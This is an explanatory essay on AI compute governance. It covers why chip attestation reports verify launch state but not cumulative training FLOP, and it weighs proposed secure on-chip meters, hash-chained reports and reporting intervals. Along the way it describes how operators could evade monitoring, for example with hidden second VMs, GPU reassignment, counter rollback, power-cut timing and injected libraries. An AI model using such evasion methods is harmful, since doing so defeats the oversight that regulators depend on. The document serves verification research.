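# Why launch-time attestation cannot verify what AI hardware computed over a period

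## What does an attestation report prove, and what do compute rules ask?

Attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party evidence of what the chip is and what software it started with. The chip sends a short signed report, and the recipient checks the signature against keys that the manufacturer has published. Cloud customers use attestation to check that their software runs in the protected setting the provider promised. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using it to check that companies and states follow rules on training AI models. But such rules concern quantities that build up over weeks or months, above all the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while an attestation report describes a machine at the moment it starts. Proposals to close this gap include counters built into chips, licenses that expire, logs of workloads, and devices that copy the traffic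 on a network cable.

### How a chip attests

Attestation uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length, such as a firmware image, into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

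A computer starts in stages, which Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lays out for readers without a hardware background. Code in permanent read-only memory runs when the power comes on and loads the firmware; the firmware sets up the memory and loads the bootloader; the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and applications come last. In a *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware folds that hash into a protected register. It does not simply overwrite the register. It joins the old value to the new hash and hashes the pair:

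R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". The final value depends on every stage and their order. Software that loads late can add to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. The resulting hash, which covers the code and settings present at the start, is the *launch measurement*.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) distinguishes measured boot from secure boot. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on each stage and halts the machine if a check fails, whereas measured boot only keeps a record. A machine can therefore start software that no regulator would approve of and still measure it accurately, so whoever reads the record must judge whether the software is acceptable.

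The chain of measurements also has to start with code that no earlier code has measured. Engineers call this starting point the *root of trust*, which D'Onghia and Lioy define as a component that is "always assumed to behave in the expected manner". In practice, it consists of unchangeable code on the chip and a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. That key certifies the keys the chip uses to sign its reports, and a series of certificates links them back to the manufacturer. Without those certificates, a recipient could not tell whether a report's signature came from one of the manufacturer's chips.

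The party that wants to check a machine sends it a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh random number. The machine answers with a report, often called a quote, that contains the measurements and the challenge under one signature. The nonce prevents the machine from sending back an old report from before someone tampered with it. The checking party then verifies the signature and the certificates, and compares the measurements with the values it expected. A match is meaningful only if somebody has already examined the program and computed its hash.

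Attestation is needed when the owner of a machine can't be trusted to report what it is running. Mike Bursell, who directs an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives an example in a talk (Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*). He imagines asking an acquaintance to run a program in a protected part of a computer, because he doesn't trust the acquaintance with the program. The acquaintance says he has done so, but Bursell can't rely on that report because it comes from the person he distrusts.

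The protected part in that story is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter and whose starting state the chip can attest. Early versions held a single application, while newer ones hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One physical server may run many virtual machines. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server up, can ordinarily read everything inside each of them, but not inside a *confidential virtual machine*. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and a small separate processor on the same chip hashes the initial contents and signs the report. AI training mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which sit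 outside the main processor and its protections. Nvidia's H100 therefore has a confidential mode with its own identity and attestation chain, and a confidential virtual machine can bundle the GPU's report with its own.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip of a certain make, running certain firmware, loaded software with a certain hash and signed the statement after receiving the challenge. This holds only for someone who trusts the manufacturer's production, key handling and firmware. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior", meaning that a program's hash does not show whether the program has a hidden flaw. For rules on AI, the point extends further than they take it, because a training program has the same launch measurement whether it runs for an hour or for two months.

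Compute rules also change who distrusts whom. Engineers designed confidential computing for a cloud customer who knows the software but distrusts the company hosting it. A regulator did not write the software and has to distrust both the customer and the host, which are often the same company. The usual design also assumes that the host will not physically attack the machine, but under a compute rule the host is the party being inspected.

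### Training compute

Training a neural network means making a long series of small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Each correction takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation); the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into it, and the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. The total follows from four quantities:

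C = N × s × u × t

N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip, t is the time in seconds, and u is the utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each perform a combined 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take them 10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One such chip would take almost 800 years, and a thousand would take more than nine months.

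This is why large runs take so many chips and still take weeks. Each correction starts from the weights the previous one left, so the work cannot all happen at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast links. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) wrote that large runs at the time used hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In Mint's October 2026 op-ed *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who favor a global pause on frontier training estimate that going significantly beyond current models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. These researchers have an interest in a high estimate, because it makes evading a pause look hard.

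An outside observer who knows the number of chips, their type and the length of the run still cannot calculate the total without knowing the utilization. In the example, 29 days at full speed would come to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the real total, while 20% utilization would give half the real total. A launch report helps establish the type of chip, and therefore s. It helps establish N only for the chips that send one, and it does not establish u or t.

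Governments worry about what a model can do, and rules use compute as a stand-in for that. Shavit argues that training compute has proven an indicator of capability, and that large runs leave a large physical and logistical footprint, so the organizations behind them tend to be sizable and findable. Small projects and personal computers stay out of scope. He compares this with uranium enrichment. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration, and inspectors have checked the difference for decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

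Compute is a rough stand-in for what a model can do, as proponents of compute rules admit. Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from the scale of its training run, and that his scheme is useful only while the most advanced models need large-scale training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that even perfect verification that a party kept to a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit reduces the risk in question, which needs a separate argument.

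### Who checks whom

In the literature, the *prover* is the party that owns or runs the chips, and the *verifier* is the party that checks the prover's claims. In the domestic case, the prover is a company and the verifier is its government, which can demand records and impose civil or criminal penalties. In the international case, the prover may be a state or a state-backed company, and the verifier a rival state or a treaty body. That verifier cannot fine anyone, and it may face government hackers and tampering in the supply chain. It may also have no reason to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys every attestation report depends on.

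Shavit assumes in both cases that the prover is a *covert adversary*, a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task easier, because it needs only a high enough chance of detecting violations and doesn't have to make them impossible. It also means that the prover can't simply withhold evidence, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The assumption seems reasonable for a company facing prosecution, but for a state it depends on what the state stands to lose by being caught. No monitoring scheme can restrain a state that is willing to break an agreement openly.

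Enforcement today relies largely on self-reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer estimates the compute used for its own model and notifies the European Commission if the total passes the legal threshold. The Commission can demand documents, but it does not measure chip use directly. Self-reporting is unlikely to be enough between rival states, because a state that limits its compute while the other cheats puts itself at a disadvantage.

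That problem has become topical in late 2026. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower training of new models (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*), and the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement has no mechanism for verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance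 (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### The four questions

To enforce a compute rule, a verifier needs to know how much the prover computed, what workload it ran, which model the workload produced, and whether the prover left anything out.

The relevant quantity is *cumulative compute*, the total FLOP used to train a model over time, across all chips and stages of training. Measuring how busy a chip is at one moment does very little to establish that total.

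However, the amount of computation alone does not identify a violation. The 10,000 chips in the example could spend their month training a new model, or they could spend it on inference, which means answering requests from users of an existing one. A chip's *workload identity* is what it was doing in a given period, on which model and with which data. Some conceivable rules would require a verifier to know this in fine detail. Shavit gives the example of a rule for any model trained for more than a set number of FLOP by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on writing code. The rule would forbid such a model to exceed a certain score on a certain test. To apply it, a verifier has to know how much of the total computation went into that kind of training. Shavit also notes that training for a harmful purpose uses the same hardware as training for a beneficial one, and differs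 at most in code and data.

The test score in that rule belongs to a particular model, so the verifier must also know which model the run produced. A prover could report a large run truthfully and then present a weaker model as its product. The verifier therefore needs the *model lineage*, the chain of earlier models, data and training stages from which a model descends. Baker and colleagues think that, whatever the rule, much of the verification problem is finding out which models, data and code the prover used, so that someone can run the desired tests on them.

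All of this concerns computation that the prover has declared. The verifier must also check *completeness*, whether the declarations leave out any significant amount of computation. This is a different kind of problem because it requires establishing that something did not happen. Baker and colleagues divide it into two tasks. The verifier must account for all use of the data centers it knows about, and it must make sure that the prover has no hidden data centers and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. Attestation helps little with the second task, because every declared chip can produce a valid report no matter how many undeclared chips the prover has.

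## Why can a launch report not account for the weeks that follow?

A launch measurement depends only on what a machine contained when it started. How much the machine goes on to compute also depends on everything that reaches it afterwards and on how long it keeps working. Write S_0 for its complete state at launch and x_1, x_2, ... for the later inputs, which include commands, training data and any code loaded from disk or over the network. At each step the hardware turns the current state and the next input into a new state:

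S_t = F(S_(t−1), x_t)

If step t costs c_t FLOP, then the total C after T steps and the report R are

C = c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_T

R = Sign(H(S_0), firmware and chip details, nonce)

The inputs that arrive after launch and the number of steps determine the computation C, but the launch report R includes neither. The same report is therefore compatible with every history that begins at the launch state S_0, so a verifier can't recover C from R, even with better analysis.

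Suppose an operator has two identical servers, each with eight GPUs that can perform 10^15 FLOP per second apiece. Both have loaded the same approved training program, which waits for a command to begin. A verifier challenges both servers, and their reports differ only in the chip identifiers, nonces and signatures. Over the next three weeks, one server sits idle while the other receives the command and the data and trains at 40% utilization, performing about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP (8 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.81 million seconds). When the verifier challenges both servers again, their reports still differ only in those fields.

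An operator could narrow the range of histories consistent with a launch report by building the data and a fixed number of steps into the launch image, so that the program stops by itself. If the program takes no other input, a verifier can use its measurement to put an upper limit on the work done per launch. The measurement still doesn't show how many times the operator launched the program, or how far it got each time, since the hypervisor can pause or end the virtual machine at any point. This approach suits large runs poorly, because they read data from storage throughout and engineers restart them with changed settings.

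### What the reports contain

The argument would fail if a report had a field that grows with use. Asad and colleagues list the fields in version 5 of AMD's SEV-SNP report, which is about one kilobyte long. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, produces a signed quote. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, 2026) used it to build a network for renting other people's servers. Nvidia has not published a full specification of its confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages.

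| Report | Field | Content | What can change it after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Measurement | Hash of the initial memory and processor state | Nothing |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Policy, image and key identifiers | Launch options, such as whether debugging is off, and the owner's labels and keys | Nothing |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Platform fields | Firmware versions, security settings and active mitigations | Firmware updates and changes of settings |
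| AMD SEV-SNP | Chip identifier | Unique number of the processor | Nothing |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Report data | 64 bytes from the software in the virtual machine | Each new request |
| Intel TDX | Build-time measurement | Hash of the initial contents | Nothing |
| Intel TDX | Four runtime registers | Hashes of components loaded later | Software that adds an entry |
| Intel TDX | Platform fields | Firmware versions and launch attributes | Firmware updates |
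| Intel TDX | Report data | 64 bytes from the software in the virtual machine | Each new request |
| Nvidia H100 | 64 measurement records | Hashes of firmware and configuration | New firmware or settings |
| Nvidia H100 | Identification block | Driver and firmware versions | Driver or firmware updates |

None of these fields contains a count of the operations performed, a list of the programs a GPU ran, or a hash of the weights that training produced.

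AMD's processor measures initial memory page by page, hashing the running digest together with each page's contents, address, type and permissions. In a typical launch, those pages hold the firmware, the operating system's kernel, a small initial file system and the kernel's command line. As Asad and colleagues point out, the digest leaves out file systems the machine mounts later, code it downloads, and changes to its memory while it runs. Training code and data normally arrive in these ways. The report does include some current platform state, such as which mitigations are active now as well as at launch, but these fields concern security patches.

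Intel's runtime registers come closest to a record of later events. Software inside the virtual machine can extend one of them with a new hash at any time, by the same method as in a measured boot. For instance, it could add the hash of a training program when it loads the program. In the example, both servers would then have that hash in the register, because both loaded the program. But the program can then repeat its training step a million times without extending a register. A verifier also cannot add up the hashes in the registers, and can interpret them only with the list of entries that produced them.

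According to Gu and colleagues, the software that checks an Nvidia report downloads reference values for the installed driver and firmware and compares the report's 64 records with them. Those records almost certainly don't include a record of usage, since a hash that changed with every hour of work would not match a published value. The virtual machine requests the report during setup, and the user switches the GPU to its ready state only after the checks succeed. Programs and weights reach the GPU later, through an encrypted channel.

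This is consistent with a more recent public draft from the research organization MITRE and two companies, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The draft lists the contents of a GPU report as the model, the firmware and driver versions, and the status of confidential mode.

### Asking more often

In the network that Patidar and colleagues describe, each virtual machine answers a fresh challenge about every 72 minutes, which makes about 420 reports per machine over three weeks. Spina and colleagues recommend collecting evidence every 60 seconds by default, which would make 30,240. The two servers in the example would still produce matching reports every time. Comparing successive reports from one server doesn't help either, because no field increases with the work done. If one did, the difference between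 two readings would show how much work the server had done between them.

Frequent checks do catch changes to the software. Spina and colleagues propose them for this purpose, because a machine that passes its check at boot may later load unauthorized code or start sending data out. Their design checks whether the kernel's internal tables, the programs that start and their network connections match what the operator expects. This could raise an alarm if somebody started an unapproved training program on a server meant for inference. But an approved training program that runs for three weeks when one week was allowed would look normal throughout. Spina and colleagues also note that vendors' telemetry for monitoring the GPU itself is still evolving and has no standard.

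Samples can in principle yield an estimate of a total, but the chips' reports do not show whether the GPU was busy, so software would have to supply that reading. If the reading were trustworthy and the verifier chose the moments at random, 420 readings would give the share of busy time with a standard error of at most 0.5/√420, or 2.4 percentage points. If the operator knew the schedule, it could idle the GPUs whenever a report was due.

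### A second virtual machine on the same hardware

A confidential virtual machine often shares its server with others, so attesting one deployment is not the same as monitoring the whole chip. Gloria Z calls this difference "the gaping hole in this plan". An operator can show an auditor a compliant virtual machine and start another on the same server that runs a different model or lacks the monitoring. The isolation that keeps the host out of each virtual machine also prevents the two from inspecting each other. The compliant machine's report remains accurate but contains no information about the other one.

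The operator can also alternate GPUs between virtual machines. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host may detach a GPU from one virtual machine and attach it to another. An operator could therefore present eight GPUs in an approved virtual machine, then move six of them to a different one until the next check. Frequent challenges to every GPU would leave less time for this, because a GPU attached elsewhere can't answer through the approved machine.

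The operator may not need a second confidential virtual machine, because the host can switch off a GPU's confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026) did this routinely in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, running the same workloads on the same GPUs with the mode on and off to compare their speed. Diverting even a small share of a large cluster for several months can provide enough compute for a significant training run.

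### Attesting a program that keeps the count

Attestation can still support a count if the attested program does the counting. Gloria Z sketches this for inference: a reviewed program records the resources that each run uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. A training program could do the same. After each training step it would work out the cost from the size of the model and the amount of text, at roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token (a word or part of a word), and add it to a running total. From time to time it would hash its log, place the hash in the 64-byte report data field and request a report:

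R_t = Sign(H(S_0), H(log_t), firmware and chip details, nonce)

In practice, the program would hash the log and the nonce together to fit them into the field. The idle server and the training server would then return different reports. Part of this design already exists. The network of Patidar and colleagues puts the GPU's report and other details of the machine into the same field of the Intel quote, so one signature covers everything.

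This answers the many-histories argument, because R_t depends on what happened after launch. But the chip signs whatever 64 bytes it receives without checking them, so the verifier has to trust the program that computed the total.

That program could also observe only some of the GPU's activity. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual tools for tracing GPU activity disable themselves in confidential mode, which also restricts fine-grained timers. Both restrictions are meant to prevent leaks of protected data. A meter inside the virtual machine would probably have to count the work sent to the GPU. In one of their tests, generating a piece of text took about 181 separate commands, but the software could also record the whole sequence once and replay it as a unit. The meter would therefore have to account for what each recorded sequence contains, as well as count commands.

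A verifier could rely on such a meter if the launch measurement covers everything that affects the count, the code stays intact while it runs, no work reaches the GPUs by another route, and the record survives restarts and reaches the verifier.

An audit of WhatsApp shows how hard complete measurement is. WhatsApp's Private Processing system runs AI features, such as message summaries, and is meant to prevent WhatsApp's owner, Meta, from spying on them. It runs in AMD confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and the user's app checks their attestation. The security company Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing the system, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could compromise the virtual machines by injecting environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when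 they start. On Linux, one such setting makes a program load an extra library, which can change the program's behavior without changing its file or hash. A malicious hypervisor could also inject ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain code that the system executes. The company's account of the audit, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists "Never trust data outside your measurement" as its first lesson.

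Meta fixed all the issues before the feature's release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). So a company can fix these gaps when it wants to find them and pays for the search. But under a compute rule, the prover might build the software image itself and would benefit from any setting the measurement missed. For example, an injected library between the training program and the GPU driver could pass on twice as much work as the meter counted.

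Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not reproduce the virtual machine's image, which hindered independent review. A verifier of compute would have the same difficulty, because it reads source code while the chip's report contains a hash of the compiled image. A different timestamp in one file is enough to change that hash. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that offers private inference, partly remedies incomplete measurement. Tinfoil's measured command line commits to a configuration file, and a small measured program then enforces that file and checks the attached GPUs before anything else runs.

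Even a complete measurement at launch doesn't protect the meter from later attack. The prover is unusually well placed to attack it, because its engineers supply the data and perhaps much of the code that runs alongside the meter. AMD's hardware offers four privilege levels inside a virtual machine, and an operating system at a lower level can't reach code at the highest. A meter could run at the highest level, but the GPU driver ordinarily runs within the operating system, so somebody would have to reroute the driver's commands through the meter. Periodic checks of the kernel add some protection, though Spina and colleagues acknowledge that basic checks miss an attacker who redirects a kernel function without altering the tables those checks examine, and that file hashes may miss code that a Python program loads as it runs. The second gap matters because much training code is written in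 Python. An owner with physical access can also attack the chip itself.

A meter counts only the work that passes through it, so the GPUs would have to reject work from anywhere else. In Nvidia's attestation, the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine before sending it data, but the GPU doesn't check the virtual machine. This protects the customer's data but doesn't force the operator to use a metered virtual machine. To prevent unmetered work, a GPU would have to check the virtual machine's measurement before accepting commands, and the host would have to be unable to turn confidential mode off.

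A total held in memory is lost when the machine restarts. The program can save it to disk, but the operator owns the disk. He could copy it when the total is 10^23 FLOP, let training continue to 10^25, then restore the copy and restart, and the meter would resume from 10^23. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is still validly encrypted. In the design of Spina and colleagues, a restart resets the counter that numbers a machine's reports, and the recipient must begin again with a complete attestation. This prevents a restarted machine from being trusted on the basis of its earlier attestation, but it doesn't preserve the total. To preserve it, the meter needs storage that the operator can't restore to an earlier state, or a verifier that keeps the latest total itself.

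The verifier can account for the weeks after launch only if reports keep arriving, and the operator controls the network and the power. The operator could replay an old report if the verifier doesn't require a fresh nonce. The missing freshness guarantee in WhatsApp's attestation was one of the eight high-severity findings. The operator could also withhold reports. Spina and colleagues number the messages and treat a machine as failed once it has sent nothing for twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at the default setting. This rule is useful to a cloud customer, who can respond by withdrawing the decryption keys and sending no more data. But an operator subject to a compute rule already has the data, the weights and the keys, so the verifier can't respond that way. A machine that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or still training, and the verifier can't tell which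 from the missing report.

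## How can a chip keep a trustworthy count of its own work?

A meter inside a virtual machine is vulnerable to an operator who supplies the code around it, owns the disk that stores its total, and can route work past it. Several proposals therefore put the meter in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this a secure meter. A circuit counts some event as the chip works and stores the total where it survives a power cut. The chip signs the total together with its identity, and each signed report refers to the one before, so a missing report leaves a visible gap.

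AI chips already have performance counters that record arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, which helps engineers find out why a program is slow. But the user can reset these counters at will. O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter to be outside the user's control and resettable only under agreed circumstances.

### What to count

The simplest unit is the clock cycle, one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, counts cycles in a scheme for disabling unlicensed chips. He chose them because they track how long a chip has been in use and every AI chip can count them. Chips also probably have several clocks, which firmware could compare to detect tampering. Usage time is enough for deciding when to switch chips on or off, but not for a rule about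 FLOP.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a clock that ticks 2 billion times a second can perform at most 10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 FLOP per cycle. In a week of continuous running, its cycle counter advances by 1.21 × 10^15, so the chip has performed at most 500,000 × 1.21 × 10^15 = 6.05 × 10^20 FLOP. The cycle count is the same whether the chip ran at 40% utilization (2.42 × 10^20 FLOP), ran at 10% (6.05 × 10^19 FLOP), or was idle (close to zero).

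An upper bound is sometimes all a verifier needs. A thousand of these chips can't exceed 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in four weeks, so they can't have broken a limit of 10^25, whatever their utilization. For 10,000 chips the upper bound is 2.4 × 10^25. At 40% utilization they would have stayed just under 10^25, but a verifier couldn't prove that from the cycle counts.

The number format adds to the uncertainty. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and halving the bits typically about doubles the speed. If this chip reaches 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, a verifier who doesn't know the format has to double the upper limit. A meter that counts FLOP directly avoids both problems if it keeps a separate total for each format. It also has to weight each instruction by the number of operations it performs, because a single command to a chip's matrix unit can trigger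 thousands.

A chip's work could also be counted in memory traffic, meaning the bytes the chip moves to and from its memory, or in chip-hours. The table compares the units for one chip over one week, assuming 16-bit numbers and a memory that can move 3 × 10^12 bytes per second. Generating text for a single user uses all of that capacity because the chip rereads every weight for each new token. Training uses a third of it.

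| Unit | Idle, clock running | Generating text for one user | Training at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Clock cycles | 1.21 × 10^15 | 1.21 × 10^15 | 1.21 × 10^15 |
| Memory traffic (bytes) | Near 0 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^17 |
| FLOP | Near 0 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

Measured by memory traffic, the text-generating chip would score three times higher than the training chip, although it did less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Memory traffic is therefore more useful as a cross-check on other readings than as a measure of compute. Chip-hours have the advantage that cloud companies already record them for billing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out. Like cycles, chip-hours give only an upper limit on FLOP. Their limit is slightly looser because a chip that lowers its clock speed to save power accumulates fewer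 cycles but the same number of hours.

### Keeping the total

A cycle counter changes billions of times a second. Fast on-chip memory can keep up but loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip count in fast memory and copy the total to flash at regular intervals, such as every hour. A capacitor, which stores a little electrical energy, would power one last copy if the supply fails.

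The capacitor matters because the operator controls the power. Without it, he could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power just before the hourly copy, restart from the old total and repeat. The chip would be working most of the time, but its stored count would never increase. Without a capacitor, the chip could prevent this by adding a full hour's cycles to the total at every start, but that would overcount the work of an honest operator whose machines often crash.

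Even with a capacitor, flash does not provide a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only go up, including across power cuts. Ordinary flash is often a separate component, and anyone with access to the board can read its contents and write them back later, so the operator could lower the count by restoring an old copy. Petrie notes that signing the stored record doesn't prevent this.

Many chips contain tiny electrical fuses that firmware can burn but nobody can restore, so a count kept in them can't be reset. Manufacturers use these fuses to block a return to old firmware versions. Petrie estimates that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each hour of use, the counter would be full after just over four days of continuous use. Fuses are therefore suited to counting rare events, such as activating a license.

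To keep a running total, a chip needs rewritable memory that only its metering circuit can write to. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting standard flash inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, since attackers can use voltage disturbances to make a circuit malfunction. In Petrie's design for chips without such memory, the chip sends the regulator a request containing fresh random data each time it starts and waits for a signed answer. The same exchange could return the last total the chip reported, so rolling back the count would hide only the work done since that report.

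The total also needs a protected path from the meter to the circuit that signs it. The chip's firmware would have to read the counter and place the value in a dedicated field, rather than accept a number from the operator's software. Petrie recommends using several meters and checking that their readings are consistent, to make it harder to tamper with a wire. In the example, more than 500,000 FLOP per cycle would be impossible, and heavy memory traffic with no arithmetic would be suspicious.

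### A periodic report, field by field

With a protected counter, the chip could sign a report like this one at the end of each period k:

R_k = Sign(identity, firmware, k, restarts, start_k, end_k, H(log_k), H(R_(k−1)), nonce_k)

| Field | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Unique number, backed by the manufacturer's certificates | Ties the count to one chip, so an idle chip's report can't stand in for a busy one's |
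| Firmware version | Version and hash of the firmware | Shows whether the meter runs on code that somebody has reviewed |
| Sequence number k | 1, 2, 3 and so on | Shows how many reports are missing |
| Restarts | Number of times the chip has started | Points to moments when a rollback was possible |
| Counter at start and end | Running totals | The difference is the period's work, and each start must equal the previous end |
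| Log hash | Hash of the record of what ran | Prevents the operator from rewriting the record later |
| Previous report's hash | H(R_(k−1)) | Joins the reports into a chain |
| Verifier's challenge | A fresh random number | Shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the challenge |

The reports form a *hash chain*, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If the operator withholds report 3, report 4 still contains report 3's hash, and the operator can't construct a different report that matches it. The challenge lets the verifier use its own clock to date each report. This is useful because an attacker may try to slow a clock on the chip by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

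Suppose a verifier expects four weekly reports from the chip in the example. A full week at 2 billion cycles per second adds about 1,210 trillion cycles to its count.

| Week | Sequence number | Restarts | Start (trillion cycles) | End (trillion cycles) | Most FLOP possible from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 10,000 | 11,210 | 6.05 × 10^20 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 11,210 | 12,390 | 5.9 × 10^20 |
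| 3 | Missing | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 13,510 | 14,720 | 6.05 × 10^20 |

The chip restarted once in week 2, and its count for that week is 30 trillion cycles short, which is about four hours of running time. It was most likely switched off for that long. If the operator instead used the restart to restore an older total, they could have hidden at most four hours of work, or 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, because the verifier knows how much time passed between the reports.

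The verifier can use report 4 to bound how much the chip computed in week 3. The report's counter started at 13,510 trillion cycles, 1,120 trillion above the end of report 2. At 500,000 FLOP per cycle, the gap contains at most 1.12 × 10^15 × 500,000 = 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The count is 90 trillion cycles short of a full week, although the chip did not restart. The clock may have slowed while the chip was idle, which is normal. But if the operator had found a way to stop the counter, the gap could hide up to 6.05 × 10^20 FLOP, the most the chip can do in a week. The verifier would also have to assume that maximum if report 4 never arrived, or if the counter went back to zero at every restart. For 10,000 chips with the same gap, the maximum is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of a 10^25 FLOP limit.

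If the counter works, the verifier can learn from the next report how much work the chip did. But the log for week 3 is still missing, so the verifier lacks the evidence of what the chip was doing that week.

### How often to report

The counter is cumulative, so hourly and monthly reports give the same total, but more frequent reports let the verifier notice a problem sooner. If reports are due at intervals of I and the verifier allows a delay g before treating one as missing, N chips with peak speed s can perform up to N × s × (I + g) FLOP before the verifier raises an alarm. For 10,000 chips and a delay of one day, that is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP with weekly reports and 2.7 × 10^25 with monthly ones. A forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP could therefore finish unnoticed under monthly reporting but not under weekly reporting. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilization could finish the same run in less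 than three days, so it would need to report at least daily.

Chips could report often without sending much data. At one kilobyte per report, 100,000 chips reporting every hour would send about 2.4 gigabytes a day. But with more reports, more will be late or lost for innocent reasons, and somebody has to investigate each one. Frequent reports also reveal more about the operator's work, which companies may regard as a trade secret.

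### What exists today

Nvidia sells most of the chips in question and offers software for monitoring them, called Fleet Intelligence, which is now generally available. Nvidia first announced it as an optional service that customers install themselves, and said at the time that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. An agent program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can view them. The readings include power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and errors, according to Nvidia (2026).

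Fleet Intelligence also includes attestation. Nvidia says the service checks the GPU's signed measurements against reference values, daily or on demand. A pass means that the GPU is genuine and that its measured firmware and configuration match what Nvidia expects. The check does not cover the utilization readings, and Nvidia does not describe any signature by the GPU on them.

The readings reach the cloud through software on the operator's server, and the attestation does not check all of that software. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and fuses, but the attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. A modified driver could in principle report a busy GPU as idle while the GPU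 still passed attestation.

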